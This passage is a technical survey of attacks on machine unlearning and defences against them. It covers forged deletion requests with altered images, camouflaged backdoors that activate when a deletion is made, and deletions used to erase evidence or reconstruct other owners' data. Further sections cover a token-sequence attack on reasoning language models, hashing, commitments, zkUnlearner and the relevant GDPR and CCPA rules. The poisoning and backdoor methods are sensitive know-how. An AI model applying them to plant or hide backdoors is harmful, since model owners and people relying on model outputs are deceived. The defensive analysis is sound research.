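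Their simplest version blends each image with one from another class, so that deleting pictures of airplanes also damages the recognition of cats. This had little effect. With 400 blended images, accuracy on cats was 1.4 points lower than after an honest request, and two other datasets showed no additional loss. Shifting the images towards the model's decision boundary, where a tiny change would alter the prediction, did much more damage. The CIFAR-10 model originally recognised 87.8% of airplanes. An honest request to delete 400 airplane images, a tenth of the class, reduced this to 81.7%, while a request using altered images reduced it to about 29.5%. With 2,000 altered images, it fell to about 2%.

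The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. After one request with 2,000 altered images, the model mislabelled as cats 378 airplanes that it had previously recognised correctly, compared with 5 after an honest request.

Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's performance after each deletion. This would expose the worst attacks immediately, and the company could then restore the previous model. The company would have to check every class separately, because the request with 400 images reduced overall accuracy by only about six points more than an honest one. Restoring the previous model would also undo the deletion, so the company would still have to find out whether the owner was entitled to one.

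Both studies used image classifiers. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Attackers can add a short, specially chosen sequence of tokens to every text in the deletion request. This generally did more harm than using carefully selected genuine data. The paper also notes that requests are hard to verify without the original training data.

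### Can the company recognise an altered file?

The company could compare each file in a request with what the owner originally sent. An honest owner may no longer have an identical copy, however. If hospital B has saved a scan again as a JPEG, which discards some detail to save space, many pixels will have changed. The company therefore has to accept small differences, and Huang and colleagues tested six ways to measure them:

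- Average hashing shrinks the image to a small grid of grey squares and records which squares are brighter than average.
- Difference hashing records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour.
- Perceptual hashing records the coarse patterns of light and dark in the image.
- Wavelet hashing does something similar but breaks the image down with a different mathematical method.
- LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares their internal representations.
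- Pixel distance compares the two images pixel by pixel.

Unlike the cryptographic hashes described earlier, these image hashes change only slightly when the image changes slightly. The company can store just a hash or a list of numbers for each image if it uses one of the first five measures, but it needs the original images for pixel distance. With every measure, the company rejects a file if its distance from the nearest stored image exceeds a threshold.

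The researchers compared 100 altered CIFAR-10 images with honest JPEG copies at different quality levels. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image is farther from the stored images than a randomly chosen honest copy. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker could alter the images without limit, most scores were above 0.7. When the attacker kept the total change small, many scores fell well below 0.5, meaning the altered images were usually closer to the stored images than the honest copies were. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest of the six measures. Keeping the changes small made the attack only slightly less damaging.

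These scores limit what any threshold can achieve. Take an altered image that the company catches and an honest copy that it accepts. The altered image must be the more distant of the two, so every such pair counts towards the AUROC. Therefore

$$(\text{share of altered images caught})\times(\text{share of honest copies accepted})\;\le\;\text{AUROC}$$

A company that accepts 95% of honest copies can catch at most 74% of the altered images with a score of 0.7, and at most 32% with a score of 0.3. Even a 95% acceptance rate is too low if the company rejects a whole request because of one suspicious file. If it judges each file independently, it would accept a request from an honest owner with 100 files only 0.6% of the time.

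Membership inference, which tests whether the model was trained on the file, is no better. Hu and colleagues consider it too inaccurate and too computationally demanding for this purpose. They also doubt that general anomaly detection methods would work, because the service has no comparable data to show what a normal request looks like.

### Keeping the owner's file out of the calculation

Huang and colleagues suggest that the company search its stored training data for the closest match to the submitted file and delete that instead. Small alterations to the file then have no effect, because the company calculates only with its own copy. The search would have to be limited to the requesting owner's records, since hospital B could otherwise send a scan that resembles record 7 and get hospital C's data deleted. It also needs a maximum distance between the file and its match, or even random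 pixels would match something.

Requests by index make the search unnecessary. Hospital B has already committed to records 4, 5 and 6 in a fixed order, so it can ask the company to delete "the second record in my commitment" without sending any data. The signed masks in zkUnlearner work this way. Hospital B cannot name a record outside its own commitment, and it doesn't matter if it has since saved a scan in another format. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* that attacks with altered data fail when the request contains only an index. The hospital can still do harm by choosing which of its genuine records to withdraw.

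To use indexes, an owner needs to keep a list of each record's position in the commitment. A patient of hospital B probably doesn't know that her scan is the second record in a commitment, so she has to ask the hospital to make the request for her. If the hospital has lost its list, it may have to go back to comparing files.

Exact hash matching is simpler and needs no fixed order. The company stores a cryptographic hash of every training record and rejects any file whose hash is not on the list, which stops all the altered images described above. Hu and colleagues raise two objections:

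1. The company would also reject honest owners whose files have changed through compression or conversion, and wrongly refusing a deletion could lead to fines under the General Data Protection Regulation.

2. A cloud service that is not supposed to know the training data could use the hashes to find out whether a particular person's record is among them.

Commitments that include a secret random number would solve the second problem but not the first, which owners can reduce by keeping an unchanged copy of everything they contribute.

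Ma and colleagues also present an attack that passes exact hash matching. The attacker contributes specially prepared data and later requests the deletion of exactly the same data, so it never needs two different files with the same hash. Where they describe the attacker gaining access to the training data through "collision", they mean collusion with the model's developer or with other owners. Hash matching is therefore still a reliable way to reject data that an owner never contributed.

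The company also has to know who is making the request. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023), a survey, lists proof of data ownership among the things a right to be forgotten requires besides unlearning. With a digital signature, the company can check that a request for record 5 comes from hospital B and not from a competitor with a copy of the scan. But authentication alone would not have stopped the attack by Hu and colleagues, in which an authorised owner alters its own data. The company has to combine authentication with an index or an exact match.

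### Letting the company work out what to delete

For language models, an owner may want to remove everything the model knows about a person and not just particular records. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From Anchors to Supervision*, the requester supplies only a name or a short description, and the company builds the forget set from the model's own answers. The method, called MAGE, asks the model about the person $N$ times and extracts the people, works and events that it mentions. Each item $v$ gets a score for how consistently it appears:

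$$s(v)=\frac{\text{number of answers that mention }v}{N}$$

If 14 out of 20 answers mention the same album, its score is 0.7. MAGE discards low-scoring items as probable noise and asks further questions about the rest to build a network of connected memories. It then turns the connections into questions whose answer is the person's name, and the company applies an ordinary unlearning method to these questions. A second set of questions about related people helps preserve what the model should still know.

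The requester never supplies training text, so it cannot hide altered data or another person's records in the request. In a test on famous people with one common unlearning method, the score for the model's remaining knowledge of them fell from 0.68 to 0.33. A forget set built using Wikipedia and another language model reduced it to 0.37. As a side effect, the score for related knowledge also fell from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Plain gradient ascent preserved more related and general knowledge but removed less of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

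The company still has to verify that the requester is entitled to the deletion, since anyone can type in a singer's name. MAGE also depends on what can be extracted from the model, so it suits celebrities better than a patient who appears in a single record. The model may give no consistent answers about the patient even if the record influences its predictions.

A requester can also do harm by choosing which names to have deleted. Language models store knowledge about different things in overlapping parts of their parameters, so deleting knowledge of one thing can damage knowledge of another. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, selected permitted names whose internal representations overlapped strongly with those of a target that nobody had asked to delete. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's knowledge of the target fell by 0.33 on average,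 compared with 0.05 after requests for the same number of random names. Knowledge of unrelated things fell by only 0.08.

The researchers propose that the company identify the knowledge at risk before the deletion and restore it afterwards. In one test on general facts with an 8-billion-parameter model, the deletion lowered the target's score from 0.84 to 0.50, and the repair raised it to 0.80. But the score for the names the requester had asked to delete also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59, so the repair partly reversed a legitimate deletion.

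### When the data is gone or nobody is registered as its owner

Many of these remedies require the company to have kept the training data and to know who contributed it. A company has fewer ways to protect itself if it erased the data to protect the owners' privacy or if it trained on text from the internet.

| Remedy | Stops altered data? | If the company has not kept the data | If the text was scraped and has no registered owner |
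|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Impossible | Possible if the company can find the text |
| Measuring similarity | Not reliably | Possible with stored hashes, but not with pixel distance | Possible, but does not establish who owns the text |
| Deleting the closest stored match | Yes | Impossible | Possible, but does not establish who owns the text |
| Index in the owner's commitment | Yes | The owner must send the record again | Impossible, because there is no commitment |
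| Exact hash matching | Yes | Possible with stored hashes | Often fails, because the requester's copy differs |
| Authenticating the requester | Not by itself | Possible | Requires some other proof of ownership |
| Forget set built from a description | Yes | Possible | Possible, but requires some other proof of entitlement |

If the company has erased record 5, it can use an index to identify which record to delete, but not to recover the record's contents. Hospital B could resend the record with the secret random number from its commitment, and the company could check both against the commitment before using the record. Hospital B would then need an exact copy, as with hash matching.

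Scraped text is harder to handle. Companies usually clean web pages and split them up before training, so an author's own file will rarely have the same hash as the version in the training set. Hashes of short passages, such as those Liu and Sharma record during training, would match more often. But a match shows only that the model was trained on the passage, and the person who submits it may have copied it from someone else. Even if the author can prove ownership, for example by showing control of the website, other sites may have copied the text, and the company would have to find and delete those copies too.

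## Can a valid deletion request be an attack?

Suppose hospital C asks the company to delete scans that the hospital contributed. The signature is genuine and every hash matches, so the request passes all the membership checks. The request can still do harm, because hospital C chose which records to contribute and now chooses which of them stay.

### A backdoor that stays hidden until a deletion

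Di, Douglas and colleagues described this kind of attack in *Hidden Poison* (2022). The attacker contributes poisoned records and camouflage samples, which suppress the effect of the poison during training, so the model behaves normally when the company tests it. Later the attacker asks the company to delete only the camouflage samples, and the poison takes effect. Di and colleagues used this method to make a model misclassify one chosen image, and later researchers used it to hide backdoors.

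Imagine that hospital C contributes several thousand scans instead of two. Among them are 100 scans of sick patients with a small mark in the corner and the false label "healthy". Another 500 scans of sick patients have the same mark and the correct label. With $p$ poisoned scans and $c$ camouflage samples, the share of marked scans with the false label is

$$\frac{p}{p+c}=\frac{100}{100+500}\approx 17\%$$

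The mark is a poor predictor of "healthy", so the model gives it little weight. Once the company deletes the 500 camouflage samples, all the remaining samples with the mark are labelled "healthy", and a retrained model learns that the mark means "healthy".

*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) tested such an attack on image classifiers, and its results for CIFAR-10 are close to this simple count. With one camouflage sample per poisoned image, the backdoor worked on 52% to 63% of images with the trigger, compared with 50% from the count. With five, it worked on 17% to 19%. On three other datasets, five camouflage samples suppressed the backdoor further, to averages between 7% and 12%.

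### What the attacker has to know

According to Alam and colleagues, the original attack requires full access to the trainer's model. UBA-Inf, an attack from 2024, requires only a substitute model, which the attacker trains on additional data. ReVeil requires neither model, because its camouflage samples are images with the trigger, some faint noise and the correct label.

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes an attacker that plants a weak backdoor and then works out which of its own records the company would have to delete to strengthen it. The attack uses no camouflage.

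ReVeil's poisoned images have false labels, which a careful reviewer could notice. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the poisoned images and the camouflage samples all have correct labels. The attacker adds a faint pattern to images that already belong to the class the backdoor should produce, and takes the camouflage samples from other classes. To design the patterns, the attacker has to simulate both the training and the deletion on a similar model of its own.

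These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | False labels? | Backdoor works before deletion | Backdoor works after deletion | Share of training set deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Half of the training data and full knowledge of the model | No | 37.4% | 86.3% | 3.9% |
| Alam and colleagues | Only its own data | Yes | 17.9% | 99.3% | 4.7% to 31% |
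| Zhao and colleagues | A similar model and additional data | No | 12.7% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

The numbers in the last column affect how easily the company would notice the attack. For one of its four triggers, ReVeil adds 5,000 poisoned images and 25,000 camouflage samples to 50,000 clean images. The attacker supplies more than a third of the training set and asks the company to delete nearly a third of it. A request to delete 250 images, as in the attack by Zhao and colleagues, could look routine.

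Zhao and colleagues also tested whether deleting the camouflage really causes the change. They used a first-order method, which is a form of gradient ascent:

| Training data | Deleted images | Backdoor works before | Backdoor works after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Random clean images | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Clean images and poison | Random clean images | 60.7% | 83.6% |
| Clean images, poison and camouflage | Unaltered originals of the camouflage samples | 12.7% | 36.8% |
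| Clean images, poison and camouflage | Camouflage samples | 12.7% | 87.9% |

The camouflage clearly matters, but about a third of the increase in the last row occurs even when the company unlearns the unaltered originals instead, so the update itself seems to strengthen the backdoor. The update also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 83%, which a company that tests its model would notice.

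### Exact retraining completes the attack

Retraining from scratch doesn't stop the attack, because the poison is still in the remaining records. Alam and colleagues used SISA, an exact method, and the backdoor worked 99.3% of the time after the deletion, almost the same as the 99.1% for models trained without camouflage. The company could publish a valid proof for this deletion, since it did exactly what hospital C asked.

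Zhao and colleagues also report a large effect with SISA, with the backdoor's success rate rising from 8.9% to 89.0%, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. The request covers 250 of 1,500 camouflage samples, so 1,250 remain after exact retraining. In another experiment, the backdoor worked 22% of the time on a model trained with 1,000 camouflage samples and 61% of the time on a model trained with none. That experiment used triggers designed for a different unlearning method, which may explain part of the gap. The evidence from ReVeil is stronger because it fits what exact retraining should do.

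The company should therefore test every retrained model as thoroughly as a new one. This would probably expose many of ReVeil's backdoors, since three standard detectors detected its simplest trigger when there was little camouflage. It may not be enough against Zhao and colleagues' attack. Even after the deletion, STRIP, which flags images whose predictions stay unusually stable when the images are blended with others, could not reliably distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

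### Can deletion alone create a backdoor?

Liu and colleagues also describe an attack that uses no poisoned data. The attacker searches together for a small set of its own records to delete and a faint pattern that would fool the resulting model. An attacker that held 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data had to delete 2.1% of the training set to make the pattern work 72% of the time. When the attacker held half of the data, the pattern worked 92% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 79%.

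These figures don't show how much the deletion contributed. The comparison attack used both a random pattern and random deletions, and a carefully designed pattern can sometimes fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their pattern fooled the original model. They also tested this version only with approximate unlearning. With exact retraining, the backdoor would have to arise from ordinary training on unpoisoned data.

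### Deleting the evidence

An attacker can also use deletion to hide evidence of an attack. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the backdoor works from the start, and the attacker requests deletion of some of the poisoned records once it has achieved its aim. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the backdoor worked 97.3% of the time before the request and 0.1% afterwards, so an auditor who examined only the model produced after deletion would find hardly any trace of it.

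The attacker deleted 250 of 2,500 poisoned images, and the experiments used only approximate methods. Exact retraining would leave 2,250 poisoned images, or 4.5% of the training set. Song and colleagues found that the backdoor worked about 90% of the time when 3% of the images were poisoned and 98% when 5% were. The backdoor would almost certainly survive exact retraining unless the attacker deleted nearly all the poisoned images. It seems to be erased largely because the approximate update changes the model too much, which also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to 83%.

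If hospital C withdraws all its poisoned records, exact retraining removes the backdoor. To prove what happened, the company then needs the old model and the deleted records themselves, because investigators cannot detect a backdoor from hashes alone.

### Requests that lower accuracy or distort confidence

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* distinguishes them by how many records they can have deleted, which ones, and what they know about the model and its training data. An attacker who had up to 30% of the records deleted at random barely reduced the accuracy of retrained models on three image datasets, although SISA lost somewhat more because each of its models had less data left.

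Approximate unlearning methods can fail even without an attacker. Fisher unlearning adds noise to the parameters according to how strongly the predictions depend on them. After deleting a random 5% of CIFAR-10, it left a model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The paper tested it without the repair step that often follows.

An attacker can do much more damage with the same number of deletions by choosing which records to delete. Influence unlearning estimates how much each record shifted the model's parameters and reverses the shift. On MNIST, the model had 90.2% accuracy after this method removed 25 images of one digit. When the attacker picked 25 images according to the model's outputs, accuracy fell to 11.7%. A model retrained without those 25 images reached 98.7%, so the update method caused the damage rather than the loss of the data.

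Deletions can also make a model less useful without lowering its accuracy. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose deletions that change a model's confidence but not its predictions. On CIFAR-10, these deletions raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 to 34 percentage points, while random deletions had no effect. Similar attacks worked on medical images of skin lesions. If doctors send a specialist only the cases the model is uncertain about, an overconfident model could keep wrong diagnoses from being reviewed. The company would have to monitor confidence as well as accuracy after each deletion.

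### Data that makes deletion expensive

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld showed in *Hard to Forget* (2022) that an attacker can also drive up the company's computing costs. They attacked a fast unlearning method with a formal guarantee. The method keeps an upper limit $e_i$ on the error that each deletion may leave behind, and the company has to retrain fully once

$$\sum_i e_i > B$$

for an agreed budget $B$. Suppose the budget is 1 and an ordinary record adds 0.01. The company can then carry out 100 deletions before it has to retrain. If hospital C designs its records so that each adds 0.25, the fifth request forces a full retraining.

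The company can limit how much retraining deletion requests cause by collecting them and retraining on a fixed schedule. The number of retraining runs then doesn't depend on the requests, but every owner waits longer for their data to be deleted.

### Requests chosen after seeing the model

An adaptive requester looks at the published model before deciding what to delete. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that such requests break SISA's guarantee because SISA assigns records to shards at random.

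Suppose there are two shards, and hospital A can tell from the model's outputs whether its records 1 and 2 are in the same one. It asks the company to delete record 3 only if they are. So whenever the company deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 share a shard. Retraining from scratch without record 3 would put them together only half the time. The company has followed the procedure exactly, but its model no longer has the distribution that exact unlearning requires.

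Gupta and colleagues use differential privacy to hide the random choices made during training. This is an unusual use, since differential privacy normally hides the records. Suppose that moving one record to the other shard changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. After hospital A's request, the probability that records 1 and 2 share a shard is then at most

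$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the limit is 52.5%, close to the 50% of fresh training. The protection weakens as the company publishes more models. After 20 publications with $\varepsilon=0.1$ each, the simplest estimate adds these values to a total of 2, which raises the limit to 88%. Keeping the total low requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

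The pattern of requests can also preserve deleted information. Suppose hospital A learns from the model whether the patient in record 5 is ill, then deletes record 1 if so and record 2 if not. When hospital B later deletes record 5, anyone who knows hospital A's rule can still infer the diagnosis by checking which of the other two records is missing. Cohen and colleagues credit Chourasia and Shah with this observation, which applies even if the company retrains fully after every request.

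Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, studied how much valid deletion requests can reduce a model's accuracy. They distinguish requesters who adapt their requests from those who fix them in advance, and individuals from groups that know the whole training set. For a simple model that memorises its data, they prove that a group can cause at least 1.5 times as much accuracy loss as individuals.

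The proof uses two equally common diseases. The requesters can delete up to the average number of records per disease, and they remove a disease from the model only if they delete all its records. Each disease has a roughly even chance of having too many records to delete. A group that knows how many records each disease has fails only when both have too many, so it succeeds about three times out of four. Individuals who have to guess which disease has fewer records succeed about half the time.

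With full retraining, an ideal group gains nothing from being adaptive, because the final model depends only on which records are gone. The experiments seem to contradict this. Cianfarani and Cohen deleted 9,000 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in steps of 1,000, retrained, and measured the final accuracy:

| How the requester chose images | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By estimated value to the model, calculated once | 81.6% |
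| By estimated value to the model, recalculated after each step | 62.7% |

The theorem is about the best possible requester, while both value-based methods are rules of thumb. Recalculating improves the rule, but a group that knows all the data could train its own models and recalculate in advance, so keeping the intermediate models secret would not stop it.

The approximate method SCRUB lost almost no accuracy, and Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist adaptive requests better. The attack also requires deleting 36% of the training data, far more than most single owners hold.

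### What deletions reveal about the other owners

Hospital C has already learned another hospital's data from a changed median. Cohen and colleagues show the same problem with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups. K-means assigns each record to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Suppose the company sorts the eight patients by age into two groups and publishes the average of each. The younger group contains the ages 49, 52, 57, 61 and 66, with an average of 57. The older group contains 70, 75 and 81, with an average of 75.3. Hospital C now deletes record 8, the 81-year-old. The older group's average falls, so the 66-year-old is now closer to that group and changes sides. The younger group's average becomes 54.75, and hospital C calculates

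$$5\times 57-4\times 54.75=66$$

This is the age of hospital B's patient in record 5. Hospital C needs to know the group sizes, but Cohen and colleagues show that an attacker can often work them out from the published averages.

Their reconstruction attack, in which a few deletions expose almost everyone, also works on a small scale. A version without noise uses hospital B's three patients, of whom the second and third are ill. Hospital C contributes three filler records that contain no medical information. The agreed task depends on how many fillers are in the dataset:

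| Fillers left | The company publishes the number of ill patients among | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Records 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Records 5 and 6 | 2 |
| 1 | Records 4 and 6 | 1 |

The first result alone does not reveal which of the two patients is ill. Hospital C then deletes two fillers, one at a time, and the company retrains perfectly after each deletion. From all three results, hospital C can calculate that the value for record 4 is $(1+1-2)/2=0$, so this patient is healthy and the other two are ill.

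In the full construction, the company may add noise to its answers and only needs to estimate the number of fillers. There are $n$ questions about the data, and the company answers $t$ of them at a time. With $k$ for the permitted error in the count, the attacker needs

$$\frac{3kn}{t}$$

fillers. Increasing $t$ reduces this number, but the noise that protects each single publication has to grow too. Cohen and colleagues prove that for large datasets, $t$ can be large enough for a few fillers to suffice while the noise is still too small to prevent the reconstruction.

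### Protecting the owners who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that limits what deletions reveal about everyone else. Let $A(D)$ be the first published result, $y_1,\dots,y_k$ the deleted records, and $A(D,y_1,\dots,y_i)$ the result after $i$ deletions. The algorithm is "undeleted-safe" for up to $k$ deletions if there is a procedure $\text{Sim}$ with

$$\text{Sim}\big(A(D),y_1,\dots,y_k\big)\approx\big(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\dots,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\big)$$

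Under this guarantee, anyone who knows the first result and the deleted records could have produced all the later results without the remaining data. Stronger versions also cover attackers who choose each deletion after seeing earlier results.

Exact sums meet the definition. The ages of the eight patients add up to 511, and after hospital C deletes the 49-year-old's record, the company publishes 462, which hospital C could have calculated itself. A public bulletin board from which users can remove their own messages also meets the definition, although several earlier definitions exclude both exact sums and such boards. The exact median does not meet the definition, because the new median can be the value of someone who never asked for a deletion.

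The company can also add noise to the first sum and then subtract each deleted value exactly. This gives the remaining patients differential privacy, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. The same approach works for any model that the company can calculate from a few sums over the data, but deep neural networks generally can't be calculated this way.

The definition does not protect the person who leaves, since subtracting 462 from 511 reveals their age. It also does not require the company to delete anything. Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm satisfies the definition if it publishes one result and ignores every later request. A company would therefore need both this guarantee and a guarantee of deletion.

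### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. Exceptions include legal claims and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, but a drop in the accuracy of a commercial model is not by itself an exception.

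Article 12 normally gives the company one month to respond. The company can take up to two more months for complex or numerous requests if it explains the delay within the first month. Under Article 12(6), it can ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. Article 12(5) lets it charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the company has to demonstrate this. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same words in a case about complaints to data protection authorities. It held that a large number of requests is not enough and that the authority must show an abusive intention.

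In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 12(5) as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would add a ground for refusing requests from people who misuse their right of access for purposes other than data protection, but this ground would not cover erasure. The amendment would also lower the standard of proof for excessive requests of any kind, requiring only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive.

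If a business can verify a deletion request, California's Consumer Privacy Act requires it to delete the personal information it collected from the consumer. The business has 45 days and can extend this once by another 45. It must be more certain of the requester's identity when the information is more sensitive or a wrongful deletion would do more harm. It can refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests but, as in the EU, has to justify the refusal. It can also keep data it reasonably needs for security. Much medical data falls under other laws.

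It is less clear when these rights apply to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is. California law has stated since 2025 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

All these rights belong to individuals. Hospital C is an organisation, so Article 17 gives it no right of its own to withdraw 500 scans. That right has to come from its contract with the company, and the contract can require notice, a reason or a security test before the scans are withdrawn. If the company only processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the GDPR also requires the contract to let the hospital choose between deletion and return when the service ends.

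The contract cannot take away the patients' rights. If a patient asks hospital C for erasure and the hospital has to comply, Article 19 generally requires the hospital to inform the company too. The company can ask the hospital to confirm that each deletion comes from a real patient's request. This would make it harder to pass off the deletion of 500 camouflage samples as requests from 500 patients.

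Requests from a group of individuals are different because each person is exercising a personal right. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a writers' guild whose members vote to withdraw their novels from a language model. Each author is still exercising that right even if the requests damage the model or are meant to put pressure on the company.

### When can the company refuse or delay?

A short, announced delay is the easiest to justify. If the company retrains once every few weeks, it can process many requests together, which limits costs and gives adaptive requesters fewer models to compare. It can also test the new model before releasing it. But the legal deadline is a maximum, and an owner could fairly object if the company waited only to keep using valuable data.

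If the company suspects a camouflaged backdoor, it can remove all of hospital C's contributions while still honoring patients' deletion requests. The contract would need to allow this, and if the suspicion is wrong, the company would needlessly lose record 7, its only example of the rare disease.

The exception for legal claims may also let the company carry out the deletion honestly while keeping the old model and the suspicious records as evidence for an investigation. It would have to store them separately, keep them no longer than necessary and stop using them for training or predictions.

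Replacing deleted records with similar ones, which *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* calls healing, is more doubtful. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a single extra pass through the data raised accuracy from 66.8% to 90.1%, close to the 91.0% of full retraining. But training on the remaining records alone often did about as well, so the substitutes may not justify setting aside 30% of the data, as was done in the experiment.

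Healing can be honest if the company removes the requested record and discloses the replacement. The paper also considers unlearning that satisfies formal requirements without removing the knowledge. A company that did this would be faking a deletion, even if it were trying to protect itself from a saboteur.

If the company refuses a deletion request, it has to tell the requester, give its reasons and leave the record on the training list. If the requester is an individual, the GDPR also requires the company to tell them that they can complain to an authority or go to court. A dishonest company could still call every inconvenient request an attack, so it should have to prove the claim to someone outside the company.

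## Which designs protect both sides at once?

The company cannot combine all the defences described so far, because some of them work against each other. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports this problem even among protections that serve a single party. Methods for proving who owns a model or its training data became less effective when the trainer also used differential privacy or hardened the model against altered inputs. When the parties distrust each other, one side can also mistake the other's safeguard for an attack.

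### Protections that conflict

Hospital B could plant a backdoor in its scans to check later whether they were deleted, but the company has good reason to treat those scans as poison. Sommer and colleagues' *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), the first version of the Athena test, typically has 5% of the owners run the test, each putting a trigger and a false label on half of its data. If all owners contribute equally, 2.5% of the training set has false labels. *TruVRF* (2024) objects that such backdoors endanger the other contributors.

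Owners can plant backdoor triggers in their data to check whether a trainer has deleted it, and the check is more reliable when several owners pool their results. On CIFAR-10, a single owner wrongly trusted a trainer that had deleted nothing in 3.8% of cases, while three owners who pooled their results did so in less than 0.001%. Sommer and colleagues then let the trainer use Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them. It weakened the test without defeating it, and it became less effective as more owners planted triggers. So as more owners run this check, malicious backdoors become harder for the trainer to remove.

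DuplexGuard, a verification method described in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, is even harder to tell apart from an attack. A backdoor shows up in the model only after the trainer deletes certain records, so its appearance confirms the deletion. Camouflaged poisoning, an attack, works the same way and differs only in the owner's purpose.

Sommer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the marked records get a label that the finished service never uses. A marked scan might then produce the answer "test pattern B", which no doctor would mistake for a diagnosis. But the company has to know this label, so a dishonest company could delete only the marked scans and pass the test.

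Hiding deletions creates another conflict. The masks in zkUnlearner keep hospital A from learning how many patients at hospital B have withdrawn consent, but they also keep it from noticing that hospital C has just withdrawn 500 scans. The company sees the masks, but it could not convince the other hospitals of a suspicious pattern without revealing hospital C's mask. The parties could instead agree on a limit $L$ for routine deletions and add one condition to the proof:

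$$\sum_i\big(b_i^{\text{old}}-b_i^{\text{new}}\big)\le L$$

Here $b_i$ is hospital C's mask entry for record $i$, so the sum counts the hospital's new deletions. The proof would reveal only that hospital C stayed within the limit. Many patients may have good reasons to leave at once, so the company should not automatically reject requests over the limit. An auditor could examine them instead.

A record's gradient replicas are other records that would have nearly the same effect on the model. Deleting them along with the record protects owners from forging, but it also lets one owner get another's data deleted. Suppose hospital A wants to remove another owner's record 7, the only one with the rare disease. Hospital A contributes an invented record with nearly the same gradient and later withdraws it. The company's check then flags record 7 as a replica, and the company deletes it too. Wang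 and colleagues call this risk "unlearning abuse". Hospital A would need a good idea of what record 7 contains. A safer rule would delete only replicas that came from the owner who made the request, since honest retraining would still use the other owners' records.

Erasing data also destroys evidence. A commitment can show which record hospital B submitted only if somebody still has the record and its secret random number. The company needs old records and models to trace poisoned data, while the patients want the company to erase them.

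### How far zkUnlearner protects both sides

Among the cryptographic designs for deletion, zkUnlearner comes closest to protecting both sides. A hospital cannot swap its data after committing to it, and it can delete only records in its own commitment. The company cannot change a signed request, skip the retraining or add records to the fixed dataset.

The protocol does not check the quality of the data or the effect of a valid request, so it does not stop false diagnoses or camouflaged backdoors. If hospital C activates a backdoor by withdrawing its camouflage samples, its signature is useful evidence that it made the request.

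The signatures could also cause delays. Every hospital has to sign a commitment to its mask before each retraining, even if it has requested no deletion. Wang and colleagues give no rule for a missing signature, so hospital C could delay hospital B's deletion by refusing to sign. A deadline would solve this if the previous mask stayed in force for any hospital that missed it.

In a federated version, the hospitals themselves would calculate the gradients and prove them correct. This would stop them from switching data during training. But each hospital would need enough computing power to generate the proofs, and the company could no longer check the records for poisoned data.

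### VeriFUL and the shared ledger

VeriFUL, a framework that *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* presented in October 2025, covers the interests of all participants in federated learning. It sets five goals for a deletion:

- completeness, meaning that no influence of the deleted data remains;
- timeliness, meaning that the parties finish without undue delay;
- correctness, meaning that they followed the agreed procedure exactly;
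- exclusivity, meaning that the other owners' contributions remain intact;
- reversibility, meaning that an owner can withdraw its request and the old performance returns.

Before a deletion, the participants agree on who will carry it out, which method they will use and who will check the result. The checks can combine cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware, a shared ledger and tests of the finished model.

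Some of these goals conflict, especially completeness and reversibility. In its hospital example, VeriFUL uses FUSED, a method that freezes the trained model and retrains only small adapters that overwrite the unwanted knowledge. Removing the adapters restores the old model, so Hospital B can change its mind, but a dishonest company can also recover what the model learned from the deleted data.

One of the tests VeriFUL suggests could reject honest companies. VeriFUL gives a performance drop of more than 90% on the deleted data as an example of successful deletion, but an honestly retrained model can still do well on deleted records if they resemble the ones that remain. A company could also pass this test by deliberately damaging the model. The suggested test for exclusivity is more useful, because each remaining owner checks that accuracy on its own test data has changed by no more than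 about half a percentage point, which could also expose some harmful requests.

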